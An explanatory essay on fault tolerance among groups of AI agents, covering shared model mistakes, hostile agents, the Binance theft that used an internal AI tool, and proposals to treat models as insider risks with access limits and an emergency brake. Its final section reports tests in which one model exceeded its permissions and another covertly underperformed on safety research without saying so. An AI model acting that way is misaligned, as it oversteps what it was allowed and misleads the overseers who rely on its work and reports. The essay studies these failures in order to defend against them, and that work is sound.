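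Some mistakes that models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim and its opposite separately, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share a mistake. After a correction for the general tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared mistakes in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect a shared mistake when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

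No method of choosing among models' answers can succeed on more than 1 − β of the questions, where β is the share that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, in tests of 67 leading models, estimates based on pairs of models put β too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions, β was close to zero, so at least one model was almost always right. A designer who tests a group on multiple-choice questions may therefore overestimate how well it will do on open-ended work.

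### Counting the faulty members

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that AI agents break two assumptions of classical fault tolerance: that the designer knows a fixed limit on the number of traitors, and that honest participants behave in a predictable way that others can verify. If two processors given the same inputs produce different outputs, something has failed, but two healthy agents may answer the same question differently, so their disagreement proves very little about whether either is faulty.

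Lee and colleagues count mistakes as faults. They call an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information, even if it follows the procedure and is just not good enough at mathematics. This fits the idea of protecting a group from deviations whatever their cause, but it makes the limit on faulty members much harder to meet.

In the test with 100 competition problems, F was 3, so the traitor and the two weak agents already used up this allowance. Before the conversation, the strong agents were right 81 percent of the time and the weak ones 26 percent. If their mistakes were independent and the traitor was always wrong, more than three of the seven agents would be wrong on about 38 percent of the problems. In practice, agents tend to fail on the same hard problems, so this probably happens less often, but when it does, almost all of them may be wrong at once.

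Overestimating the number of traitors did no harm in the number game, where the filter worked when it allowed for six and there were none. It is riskier when the agents are looking for a correct answer, since dropping more neighbours can remove the only one that has it. A larger F also requires more connections, and every additional answer takes time to read and score.

It would be more practical to treat hostile members and ordinary mistakes separately when choosing the limit F, even if one filter handles both. Developers can measure how often a model makes mistakes on a given kind of task and can choose a better model, but nobody can measure in advance how many agents an attacker will take over. If all the agents run the same model and read the same documents, one malicious document might mislead the whole group, and no value of F below the size of the group would cover that.

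The experiments on small models probably overstate how serious ordinary mistakes would be with the best models of late 2026. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably have little trouble agreeing on a number. But a hostile member can still do harm in a group of capable agents, as the drop from 100 to 93 percent shows, and people also give capable agents access to more important systems.

### Agents with access to real systems

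In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance discovered the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and got that engineer to run a coding test containing malware.

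On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

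The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the AI tool was the only new element. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, stolen credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI made the attack possible, but better evidence that a tool which works as intended for its owner can become a hostile participant when someone else instructs it.

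Segal also pointed out that an employee who ran the fake coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Companies could promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The same consideration applied to reporting on missile crews, and it matters just as much when the insider is software that only its users can watch.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced AI models as *insider risks*, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. His reason is that any capable insider with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, not that the models are malicious. Companies already limit what powerful employees can do and record their actions, and Nadella wants them to do the same for models,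 with controls outside the model.

This is close to the case for immunity, because the limits apply whatever the cause of the bad behaviour. Nadella also says that no important result should depend on a single model and that no model should check its own work. The evidence on shared mistakes suggests that a second model is a weaker safeguard than a second person with separate information, though better than none. Limits on access don't have this weakness, because an agent that can't authorise a transfer can't do so by mistake, however many other agents make the same mistake.

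Nadella also proposes an emergency brake that would let an authorised person stop a model mid-task. Like Arkhipov's veto on the submarine, the brake gives someone the power to prevent harm without the power to launch anything. Stopping the model could cause harm in other settings, such as a hospital that depends on it, so it matters who may use the brake.

Developers also try to make models less likely to deviate. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on a test, designed in response to an earlier incident, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and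 that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

The model had passed a test for one kind of deviation and then deviated for a reason the test didn't cover. Limits on access would have done little to prevent this, because the model was failing to do work rather than doing something forbidden. An emergency brake wouldn't have helped much either, since somebody has to notice a problem before using it.
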